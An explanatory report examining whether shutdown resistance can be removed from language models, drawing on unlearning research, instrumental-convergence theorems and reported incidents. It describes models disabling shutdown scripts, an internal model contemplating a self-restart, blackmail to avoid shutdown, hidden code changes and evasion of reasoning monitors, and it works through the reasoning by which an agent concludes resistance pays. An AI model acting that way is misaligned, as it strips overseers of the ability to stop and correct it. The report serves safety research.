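# Can resistance to shutdown be erased from a language model that can reason its way back to it?

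## What is claimed when a model is said to have lost its resistance to shutdown

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to produce more text. Companies use these models as chat assistants and as agents that carry out long jobs on a computer. Developers sometimes want to remove something from a model after training it, and two such requests can look much alike. For example, a woman might discover that a model can recite her private phone number and ask the developer to delete the number. Testers might discover that the same model, when warned partway through a job that it will soon be shut down, sometimes edits the script that would shut it down, and ask the developer to delete that tendency too.

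Suppose both deletions succeed completely. The phone number should then stay gone, because the model can't work out the digits from anything else it knows. The woman's town might reveal the area code, but the other seven digits leave ten million candidates, and reasoning about her job or her friends doesn't narrow them down. The model would have to come across the number again, say on a web page. The tendency to disable an off-switch, however, looks more like a conclusion than a fact. To keep the model useful, the developer has to leave in place its understanding of tasks, its knowledge that a halted program finishes nothing, and its skill at editing scripts. Given a job, a shutdown warning and access to a script, a model that can reason might combine these and arrive at the deleted behaviour again. It might also work out that disabling the switch would help and still not do it.

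In this report, *shutdown resistance* is any action by which a model prevents, delays or evades an authorised shutdown, whatever its motive. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a particular way across a range of situations. An *erasure claim* is the statement that a developer has removed a disposition from a model rather than merely suppressed it. *Re-derivation* means reaching shutdown resistance afresh, during a single run, by reasoning from the goal and the situation.

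### Weights, context and written reasoning

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, set during *training*, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the method behind today's most capable systems as an enormous, automated process of trial and error, and adds that even the engineers overseeing it have little idea what goes on inside the resulting system. Developers usually begin by pretraining the model on a vast collection of documents, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

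Engineers call running a finished model *inference*. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, while the *context* varies from run to run. The context consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the files the model has opened and everything it has written so far. Behaviour depends on both the weights and the context. An experiment by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, shows how much the context alone can change behaviour. According to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita on tests from October 2026, Fangcun's team gave a DeepSeek model a series of maths problems in a simulated Linux environment. Partway through, the model received a warning that the next problem would trigger a script ending its operation. With only the warning, it disabled the script in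 39% of runs. With an explicit order to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2.56%. A developer could add that order to every context and see resistance fall about fifteenfold without any change to the weights.

Many current models produce *written reasoning* (researchers call it the chain of thought) before they answer or act. It lets a model reach in ten steps a conclusion that it wouldn't reach in one. Human reviewers can also read it, but they can't trust it blindly. OpenAI reports that models of the class of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, could evade the monitors that read their chains of thought, at least when testers instructed them to try.

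Shutdown resistance could therefore be a *stored habit*, a tendency that training has put into the weights and that appears without fresh reasoning, or the model could re-derive it during the run. An incident inside OpenAI looks like re-derivation. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, an internal model working as a researcher's assistant learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its own instance. The model considered setting up an external job to restart it, then dropped the idea. It saved handoff notes, warned the researcher of the coming interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it migrated itself to the new setup.

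As far as the report shows, nobody had told this model to survive the update, but it still thought of a restart job. This doesn't prove re-derivation, because any system administrator would think of the same thing. Pretraining text contains many examples of system administrators' work, so a habit learned from it could have produced the idea. OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams said that the behaviour did not yet amount to misalignment, but that a model which considers and prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

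### Agents, goals and the authority to stop them

An *agent*, in this field, is a model running in a loop with tools: it can run commands, edit files, browse and send messages, and it sees the results before it chooses its next step. Tools are what turn a conclusion about shutdown into a practical matter. Thornley's contrast is with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no idea that people could switch it off and no means of stopping them. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. An agent that understands its situation and has tools could disable its off-switch, make promises or threats, or copy itself to a new server, and then the outcome depends partly on the agent. (Thornley adds that anyone who objects to a machine "wanting" something can read the word as "acts as if it wanted", and the same reading will do here.)

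A *goal* is the outcome that an agent's actions work towards, and an *instruction* is a piece of text telling it what to do. The two can easily differ. "Solve these problems" is an instruction that usually gives the agent a goal for the run. "Allow yourself to be shut down" is also an instruction, but it can conflict with that goal. The model may also have goals from training that aren't in any instruction.

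*Oversight* is the ability of authorised people to monitor, correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. A system shows *deference* when it accepts authorised correction or shutdown, even when this means losing its current task. Older work uses the term *corrigible*, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues attached to it in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A model could meet the condition about being turned off and fail the one about deception, so a claim that a model "no longer resists oversight" should specify which conditions it covers.

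The word "authorised" matters in all of these definitions because a message ordering an agent to stop may come from its operator or from an outsider who planted it in a file the agent reads (prompt injection). Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShutdownMod* that unless the agent can check where a request comes from, a refusal may reflect doubt about the sender as well as unwillingness to stop. Their test therefore includes a tool for verifying the operator's signature. Training an agent to halt for anybody would teach it to defer to the wrong people and make it very easy to sabotage.

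### The robot that fetches coffee

*Instrumental reasoning* is working out which actions would serve a goal one already has. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Thornley quotes him, so the robot has a reason to disable its off-switch even if nobody built in a fear of death. An article in Scientific American about the same robot calls self-preservation "a logical consequence" of the fact that the robot cannot achieve its purpose once it is off. In a debate excerpted in the blog post *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell reduces the example to a toy decision problem. The agent's only reward comes from coffee, a "human" has some small probability of switching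 it off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button. Thorstad disputes the argument's premises, on the grounds that an agent may also have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respect for human preferences. But if the argument carries over to language models, a developer who removes every trace of self-preservation from the weights still leaves the model with other goals, from which it could reason its way back to resisting shutdown.

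### Holding back and removing

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain content. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers have commonly taken that right to cover trained models, though this is still disputed. The paper also explains that a person's phone number has no row of its own in a model's weights that an engineer could find and delete, as it would in a database. The standard remedy is to remove the person's data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. This is often prohibitively expensive, so most methods try to approximate the model that retraining would have produced.

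*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts the methods by whether they aim to remove content or only suppress it. Gradient ascent, the best-known removal method, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that each update makes the digits of the phone number less likely. Suppression methods may leave the number encoded in the model and aim only to stop the model from giving it, for instance by training it to answer "I don't know" or by adding an instruction to its prompt. However, Ren and colleagues report recent findings that many removal methods may in practice work like suppression, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that content can persist in a model's internal states while its outputs show almost no trace of it.

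Claims that a model's resistance to shutdown has been erased borrow this vocabulary, but it fits them poorly. Retraining without the phone number is at least well defined, because somebody can search the training data for the number, whereas nobody can search it for "the tendency to disable off-switches". Bogen and colleagues note that removal works on discrete pieces of training data and cannot target patterns that a model has picked up across many of them, such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule". Removing every story about a computer that refuses to die would still leave manuals on process management and text about ordinary tasks, such as solving maths problems or fetching coffee.

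### Who makes the claim, and who has to act on it

The clearest public example comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 it published an experiment in which a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios of this kind and found harmful behaviour across them. A year later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time.

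Zero blackmail in a particular family of scenarios is a test result, and it does not establish that the tendency has been erased. In the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on scenarios resembling the test lowered the measured blackmail rate without reducing misbehaviour on a separate set of audits. Two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had received that kind of training. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A clean score is therefore weak evidence that the tendency is gone from those two models, and stronger evidence for the later ones, which never trained on such scenarios. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. A follow-up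 on Anthropic's alignment blog notes the progress on blackmail but also describes agents in new simulated settings that altered records and hid a code change.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document released with the model, claims only that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This claim is more modest than saying that the model never misbehaves, and easier to check, but it leaves open whether training removed any kind of misbehaviour or only made it rarer. The card also names a limitation that affects every such test, *evaluation awareness*, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

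Someone outside the training team then has to decide how to act on such statements. It might be a company about to give an agent the passwords to its servers, an auditor, or the developer's own release committee. Biyani and colleagues list screening agents for shutdown resistance before deployment among the uses of these tests. If the disposition to resist is gone, a company might reasonably let the agent run with fewer restraints. If training has only suppressed it, or if the model can reason its way back to it, the off-switch should be somewhere the agent can't reach, whatever its test scores.

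Whoever makes that decision needs to know whether it still means anything to say that a developer has removed shutdown resistance from a model, if the model can reason its way to resisting shutdown from only a task and a warning. If it does, they also need to know which tests can still distinguish a model that has lost the disposition from one that hasn't yet had occasion to reason its way back to it.

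## How resistance follows from a goal, premise by premise

Russell's line about the coffee robot leaves most of its assumptions unspoken. To get from "finish this job" to "disable the off-switch", an agent needs four premises:

1. The agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
2. The shutdown applies to this agent and will come before it achieves the goal.
3. The agent can do something that would prevent the shutdown, and doing it is cheap.
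4. Nothing that the agent weighs more heavily forbids that action.

The agent resists shutdown if all four premises are true and it acts on the conclusion it draws from them. If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows and the agent complies. An observer can't tell from that compliance which premise was false.

An agent that believes the premises has reason to resist shutdown, even if they are false. Thornley stipulates that all the probabilities in his formal model are the agent's own. A language model that wrongly believes a reboot will wipe its work has as much reason to block the reboot as one that is right.

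### What happens when a premise is false

Continuing to run doesn't always help an agent achieve its goal. If a second robot is already on its way to the kitchen, the first can be shut down in the hallway and the coffee still arrives. The OpenAI assistant that learned an update would end its own instance wrote handoff notes, and good notes make their writer easier to replace. Shutdown can also serve an agent's goal. According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that provokes its own shutdown would pass every test for resistance, but its operators wouldn't be in control of the button.

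The premise that shutdown will come before the model finishes its task is false when the shutdown notice is about another model, or when the task will be done first. A model with ten minutes of work left has nothing to gain from blocking a shutdown that is hours away. But an open-ended goal, such as keeping a website online, is never finished, so any shutdown of the model would interrupt it.

An agent that can't prevent its shutdown complies whatever its preferences. This is true of MuZero, and of a coding agent whose off-switch is on a machine it can't reach. If an agent can prevent shutdown, it also matters how much it must give up to do so. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns agents that must sacrifice something now to influence the shutdown button later. According to the theorem, the more patient such an agent is, meaning the more it cares about later outcomes, the more it will sacrifice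 early on to keep itself running. Unfortunately, an agent also needs patience to do long jobs well.

Whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on what else it cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He separates the claim that something would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. The premises about usefulness, timing and means establish only that resistance would help, not that the agent will resist, since it may value other things more than finishing the job.

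This is the premise to work on for a developer who wants to change the model rather than its surroundings. Removing the model's ability to tell whether it is about to be interrupted, or whether an interruption would spoil its work, would make it a poor agent.

### Putting numbers on the choice

An agent that weighs gains against losses resists when:

(gain in chance of success × value of success) > cost of resisting + weight on deference

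The *weight on deference* is the penalty the agent assigns to an action for thwarting an authorised shutdown, measured in the same units as the value of success.

Suppose the agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of success if it keeps running and 0.2 if it stops, since a colleague might pick up the job. Success is worth 1, and editing the shutdown script reduces the payoff by 0.05. Resisting raises the chance of success by 0.7, so its net value is 0.65, and the agent will resist if its weight on deference is below that. If success is worth 10 and nothing else changes, the net value of resisting rises to 6.95. The same deference weight of 1 that prevented resistance when success was worth 1 is now far too low.

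The table adds some variations. The figures are invented and only the arithmetic matters.

| Situation | Chance of success if it resists | Chance if it complies | Value of success | Cost of resisting | Weight on deference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Ten times the stakes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 | 6.95 |
| Resistance works half the time | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
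| Good handoff notes | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.05 | none |
| Off-switch very hard to reach | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | none |

In the last two situations, even an agent with no respect for oversight would comply, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of situations like these.

Language models don't literally carry out this sum. In the Fangcun tests, the same DeepSeek model, given the same warning, disabled the script in some runs but not in others. An agent applying a fixed inequality would have disabled it in all of them or none. The inequality does predict that resistance should become more common as the stakes rise and less common as the downsides of resisting grow, which experimenters can check by switching the premises on and off.

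### A large weight and a strict priority

If the agent gives respecting oversight a fixed, finite weight, some job could always be important enough to outweigh it. One remedy is to let the weight grow with the stakes. Resisting shutdown can't raise the chance of success by more than 1, so a weight equal to the value of success is always enough. The agent would then have to give oversight more weight the more important it considered its own work.

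The other remedy is a *strict priority*, under which the agent first discards every action that would block an authorised shutdown and then picks the best of what remains. The value of success plays no part in the first step, so raising it from 1 to 10 or to 10 million does not make the agent resist.

A well-known drawback of strict priorities is that an agent that took one literally would never start work. Nearly every action carries some minute chance of interfering with oversight, and the agent would spend all its effort on reducing that chance. So a usable rule has to define which actions count as interference, and an agent can reason about where that line falls. It might decide, for instance, that copying itself to another server before an update is only routine maintenance.

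A model told to prioritize something might also not treat it as a strict priority of this kind. Thorstad reports that when Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models that shutdown should come before any other instruction, Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 2% of runs.

### Counting goals

The argument so far concerns an agent whose goal is known. The instrumental convergence thesis is broader. Its defenders often say that survival is useful for "almost any" final goal, a phrase Thorstad quotes from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. If that's right, a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a different task.

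*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the thesis for agents that always choose the best actions for their goal. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. Each process has a set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a rate at which the agent discounts the future. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. Shutdown is a state that the agent can enter but never leave.

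One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, at a moment when a ghost is about to kill the player. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), reduces the example to three endings: the ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death earns the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the player has to stay alive to get it.

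In the theorems, "most goals favour survival" means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour survival as favour death. With 999 ways to end up alive, one way to end up dead, and all the rewards different, death would be best in only one arrangement in a thousand.

Turner and colleagues also define *power*, roughly as the best result an agent can get from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the shutdown state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can still settle in the better of two states averages 2/3. But a route that gives an agent more power isn't always the best route for most goals. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where the route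 with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of goals.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions: the agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function, it sees the complete state of its environment, and the number of states is finite. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that the shuffling counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although AI designers usually try to specify good ones.

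### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. They instead require that the agent's way of making decisions be *retargetable*. Suppose that, for every parameter setting that leads the agent to choose death, swapping values around gives several settings that lead it to choose survival, and no survival setting is produced twice. Then the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death at least several times over. Even a simple procedure can meet this condition. One of their examples ignores its parameters and picks an ending at random.

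The paper also describes a "stubborn" procedure that doesn't meet the theorem's condition because it always picks death, whatever its parameters. An agent with a strict priority on deference would be stubborn in the same way, because giving it a different task wouldn't change whether it shut down on request. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a capable agent that takes on any job and still doesn't resist shutdown, but it doesn't show how to train one.

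Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can make it seek out the rooms beyond. Go-Explore explores much better, so it can find those rooms and go where the rewards are. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that existing agents were harmless because they were incompetent and couldn't learn the sequences of actions needed to stay switched on. The Fangcun tests show that we can no longer rely on that incompetence, at least when an agent can stay on by editing a script.

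In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied the goals that training is likely to produce, which neither result above addresses. In their model, as Thorstad describes it, training determines which behaviour is best in the states the agent visited and leaves everything else open. Every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. The agent then reaches an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or carry on into other unfamiliar states. Any reward function that favours shutting down has a counterpart in which the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the counterpart favours carrying on. It fits the training equally well, so it's equally likely. Each further state of this kind supplies another counterpart, so with enough of them the probability that the agent shuts down becomes arbitrarily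 small.

Thorstad objects that training does have some influence outside the situations it covered. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone too, even if they've never seen one. Language models likewise learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. He must be right that the assumption of equal likelihood is false for these models. But a weaker claim may be true, that some lessons don't generalize far. What Anthropic's model learned from scenarios resembling the blackmail test, for example, evidently didn't. How far a lesson about shutdown generalizes is an empirical question, and Thorstad agrees that current training may give models too little experience of shutdown requests.

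### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting reward functions. Suppose an agent's reward function gives 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to anything else. The agent will shut itself down. It would do something else if the 3 were swapped with the reward for some other state, but its behaviour depends on the reward function it has, not on the swapped versions.

His other example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going in. One could reasonably answer that a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, but doing so gives up the original argument, because the result then depends on what the agent values rather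 than on how many states the modeller drew.

Both objections seem right, and they mean the count gives almost no evidence about a particular trained model, whose developers chose its training with some care. But they don't weaken the four premises. An agent that has been given a long job and can't finish it if it stops has a reason to continue, and we can see that without shuffling its rewards.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reformulates the convergence thesis without counting states. In his framework, a position lets an agent bring about a range of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and more. An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose goals are drawn at random without favouring any outcome, is more likely than not to choose the more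 powerful position. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Survival seems to meet the theorem's condition, because a destroyed agent has just one lottery left and a surviving agent could apparently get the same one by doing nothing. Tarsney admits that this is a slight idealisation, and it is a larger one for shutdown. If an agent disables its off-switch, doing nothing afterwards won't recover the results of complying, because its operators may have noticed and may no longer trust it. Resisting then closes off one possibility to keep others open, so the theorem doesn't determine what a random agent would do.

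Tarsney then proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict behaviour. His example compares two positions, each with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 does better in the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better in the second, where its expected value is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which position an agent prefers therefore depends on its goals, but the convergence thesis was supposed to let us predict its behaviour without knowing them.

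He thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost anything. In a crowded world where seeking power is risky, convergence may predict little. The agents in today's shutdown tests are nowhere near absolute power, so this part of his argument is little help in predicting what they will do. He also leaves open whether real systems' goals resemble goals picked at random.

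The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, known for his work on "instrumental divergence", is more sceptical. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't count power-seeking among them. Gallow objects that some definitions make the usefulness of power a tautology, such as defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything. Thorstad reports that Gallow's formal work finds a tendency for superintelligent agents to keep their options open. Yet Gallow argues that disempowering people could close options, by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also argues that a bias towards keeping options open is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible. An agent with a mild preference for keeping its options open might well leave its off-switch alone if tampering required a large sacrifice.

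Another criticism concerns timing and applies to a different supposed drive, *goal preservation*. In Tarsney's example, if someone changes a paperclip-making agent's goal to having as few paperclips as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. One can object that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the old goal after the change. This objection is fairly convincing for an agent that changes its own mind. It is less so for one whose operators have scheduled its retraining for tomorrow, because today the agent still wants paperclips and blocking the retraining would produce more of them. The objection hardly weakens the case for resisting shutdown, since the agent decides whether to resist while it still has its job to finish.

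### What a request to stop changes

Thornley's First Theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it manipulated the button, only about what follows. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that a request to stop can make this assumption false. His dog would rather eat something it has found than leave it, but prefers to drop it when he asks. An agent that respects human preferences might similarly prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once somebody has asked. The request adds to the right-hand side of the inequality.

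An emphatic request to stop is also evidence that carrying on could do harm, because people seldom interrupt a useful machine for no reason. In the ordinary job, resisting gained 0.7. Suppose the request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of serious harm by five percentage points, and the agent counts this harm as 20 times as bad as success is good. The added expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which exceeds the gain, so the agent stops even if it gives no weight to deference.

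This is a gap in the simple derivation, but it doesn't mean an agent will reliably accept shutdown. A notice about a routine update contains no hint of catastrophe, so it doesn't give the agent this reason to stop. And an agent that stops because it thinks its operators know something isn't deferring to them. It will carry on if it becomes convinced that they are wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

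Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it would be hard to build useful agents that can be stopped before they cause an existential catastrophe. Most of his objections are that existing theorems and experiments fall short of establishing this claim. He doesn't expect critics to dispute that some leading models already resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. Such resistance could worry a company deciding whether to give an agent its server passwords, even if it would not lead to a catastrophe.

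### Goals that don't lead to resistance

"Almost any goal" is therefore too strong, and the inequality makes it possible to say which goals are exceptions.

Some goals, such as "answer truthfully whenever someone asks," only govern how the agent behaves while it's running. Shutting down doesn't violate such a goal or leave it unfinished, so the agent gains nothing by staying on. It would gain by staying on if the goal were to give as many truthful answers as possible. An agent told to work until someone says stop also has nothing to gain by resisting, because stopping when told counts as success. Researchers have designed more elaborate goals to remove the gain from staying on.

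Some agents care too little about the future for resistance to be worthwhile. If an agent halves the value of a reward for every step it waits, and success is ten steps away, a success worth 1 is now worth about 0.001. Raising the chance of success by 0.7 is then worth about 0.0007, far less than the 0.05 the agent loses by editing the script. Such an agent would also be useless for any project that takes ten steps.

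Other goals don't depend on who achieves them. If an agent's goal is only that the bug gets fixed, and it believes its replacement will fix it just as well, it loses nothing by being shut down. It loses a great deal if its goal is to do the fixing itself, or if nobody else has the necessary context. Good notes and saved work can reduce that loss without any change to the model.

The jobs that companies most want to hand over rarely have these features. In a typical job, an agent might have to get a large program to pass all its tests by morning, with hours of work left and no colleague who knows the code. It might also have a command line on the machine that runs the shutdown script. The agent can read these facts in its context, and they make the premises about usefulness, timing and means true, whatever habits a developer has deleted from the weights. Whether the agent resists then depends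 on what it weighs against finishing the job, and whether that is enough to outweigh a job this important.

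## What removal means when the content follows from what was kept

Developers who delete ordinary facts face a milder version of this problem, because a model may be able to work out a deleted fact from others it still has. Facts are easier to count than tendencies, so researchers have been able to measure the side effects of preventing this.

### Tigers and zebras

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who wants a model to be unable to do something specific, such as help build a weapon. They divide the model's knowledge into *axioms*, the basic facts it starts from, and *theorems*, which it derives from them. In their example, the axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. The theorems are cat (anything with ears, eyes and a tail), tiger (a big, striped cat) and zebra (anything big and striped that gallops).

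Suppose a developer forbids the topic of tigers and completely deletes the concept from a model. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this by deletion, the developer would also have to remove a basic concept such as "striped", which would leave the model unable to reason well about zebras.

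Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*: the prompt gives the model back something it has lost, or something it never had. It depends on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a concept or task from a description in its context, without any change to its weights. If M is the original model, X̂ the deleted content and M̂ the model after unlearning, they write:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

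In other words, with the right prompt the unlearned model handles the deleted content about as well as the original did.

A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because even a model retrained from scratch without any mention of tigers can learn about them from a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about bombs. A developer could strip the word "bomb" from the training data, but a user could describe a substance with the relevant properties under another name, and a model that knows enough chemistry could work out the recipe.

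They argue this without an experiment, and they concede that models can't learn every task perfectly from a description. They also leave out privacy, the original purpose of unlearning. Leaving it out seems right, because a prompt could restore the woman's phone number only by containing it. The tiger prompt, by contrast, can be much shorter than what it restores, but somebody still has to know what a tiger is and write the definition.

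### When the model already has all the pieces

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which a deleted fact can be deduced from facts the model still knows, without anyone supplying a definition. In its example, about a fictional family, a developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can recover the deleted one by applying the rule that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The rule fails for stepmothers, but it works in this example.

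They define successful deletion as follows. Let K be the set of facts that the model knows before unlearning, and R a set of rules. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it when one applies the rules as often as possible. A method that sets out to delete a target fact k actually removes some set of facts U. The method has *deeply unlearned* k if

k ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

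which means that nobody can derive k from the remaining facts with those rules. If the method removed k but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning was only *superficial*.

A developer also wants to lose as little else as possible. Wu and colleagues call U *minimal* if no smaller part of it would have been enough. In the Camila example, with no other relatives around, a minimal set contains the target and either the marriage or the fact about Wyatt's father. Real families are harder because there are more ways to deduce the target. If Wyatt has a sister and the model retains the fact that Camila is her mother, the developer has to block that route too, and the facts on it may follow from still others. In the data that Wu and colleagues built, deleting one fact deeply can require removing more than ten.

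The data covers 100 invented people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Wu and colleagues taught it to four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to delete 55 family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. They scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest score. *Accuracy* is the share of all the other facts that the model kept.

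No method scored 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. Gradient ascent did best, keeping 77% of the other facts on Llama2-7b when recall was at least 0.8. So to forget that one woman has a particular child, the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On both Llama models, more than 80% of the biographical facts survived, but only about 60% of the family facts did. Gradient ascent did very little damage when it removed only the target.

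A recall of 0.8 is also a generous standard. By the definition, any recall below 1 is a failure, because the method has missed at least one member of every minimal set and the target still follows from what's left.

Some facts in the same data are easy to delete. None of the 48 rules produces a birth year or a job, so once a method has removed the fact that Sloane Lee was born in 1908, the model can't use the rules to deduce it from what was kept. The woman's phone number is like this. How easy a fact is to delete depends on what else implies it, which a developer can't tell from the fact alone.

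Whether content counts as removed also depends on who draws the inferences. Wu and colleagues fixed the rules in advance and computed what followed from them, so their scores don't depend on whether the models could make the deductions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* instead uses a judge, either a person or a strong language model, to assess the related facts that the unlearned model still holds. A model might no longer output that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still retain the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The paper counts a fact as unlearned if the judge's score for how strongly the remaining facts support it stays below a chosen limit. A weak judge could pass a model that a stronger one would fail, so a claim of deletion that was true relative to the reasoners of 2024 might no longer be true by 2026, even if the weights haven't changed.

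### Deeper deletion in 2026

Fixed rules also cover only some of the ways to reach a fact. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark that probes each deleted fact through six patterns of inference. The most familiar is a chain. For example, a model that is supposed to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France must say on which continent he held citizenship. Another is *modus tollens*, which concludes that A is false because A implies B and B is false. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and measured *forget quality*, the percentage by which unlearning reduced a model's accuracy on each kind of question.

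How well a deletion scored could depend on the type of question. One method, called task vector, trains a copy of the model heavily on the unwanted material and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had a forget quality of 63.5 on chains but only 27.6 on modus tollens. A method that redirects the model's attention away from important words scored −43.9 on modus tollens, meaning the model answered those questions better after unlearning than before. Gradient ascent on the same model scored higher on modus tollens (88.6) than on direct questions (72.0), so indirect questions don't always recover more of the unwanted material.

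Methods that achieved strong forgetting tended to damage the model. On the questions drawn from Wikidata, one method achieved a forget quality of 93% on the Llama model but halved its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The 93% is therefore hard to interpret, because a model with weakened reasoning may fail an indirect question even if it still has the facts. Another method preserved 99.2% of the model's reasoning score, but Qian and colleagues found that it didn't effectively remove the target knowledge.

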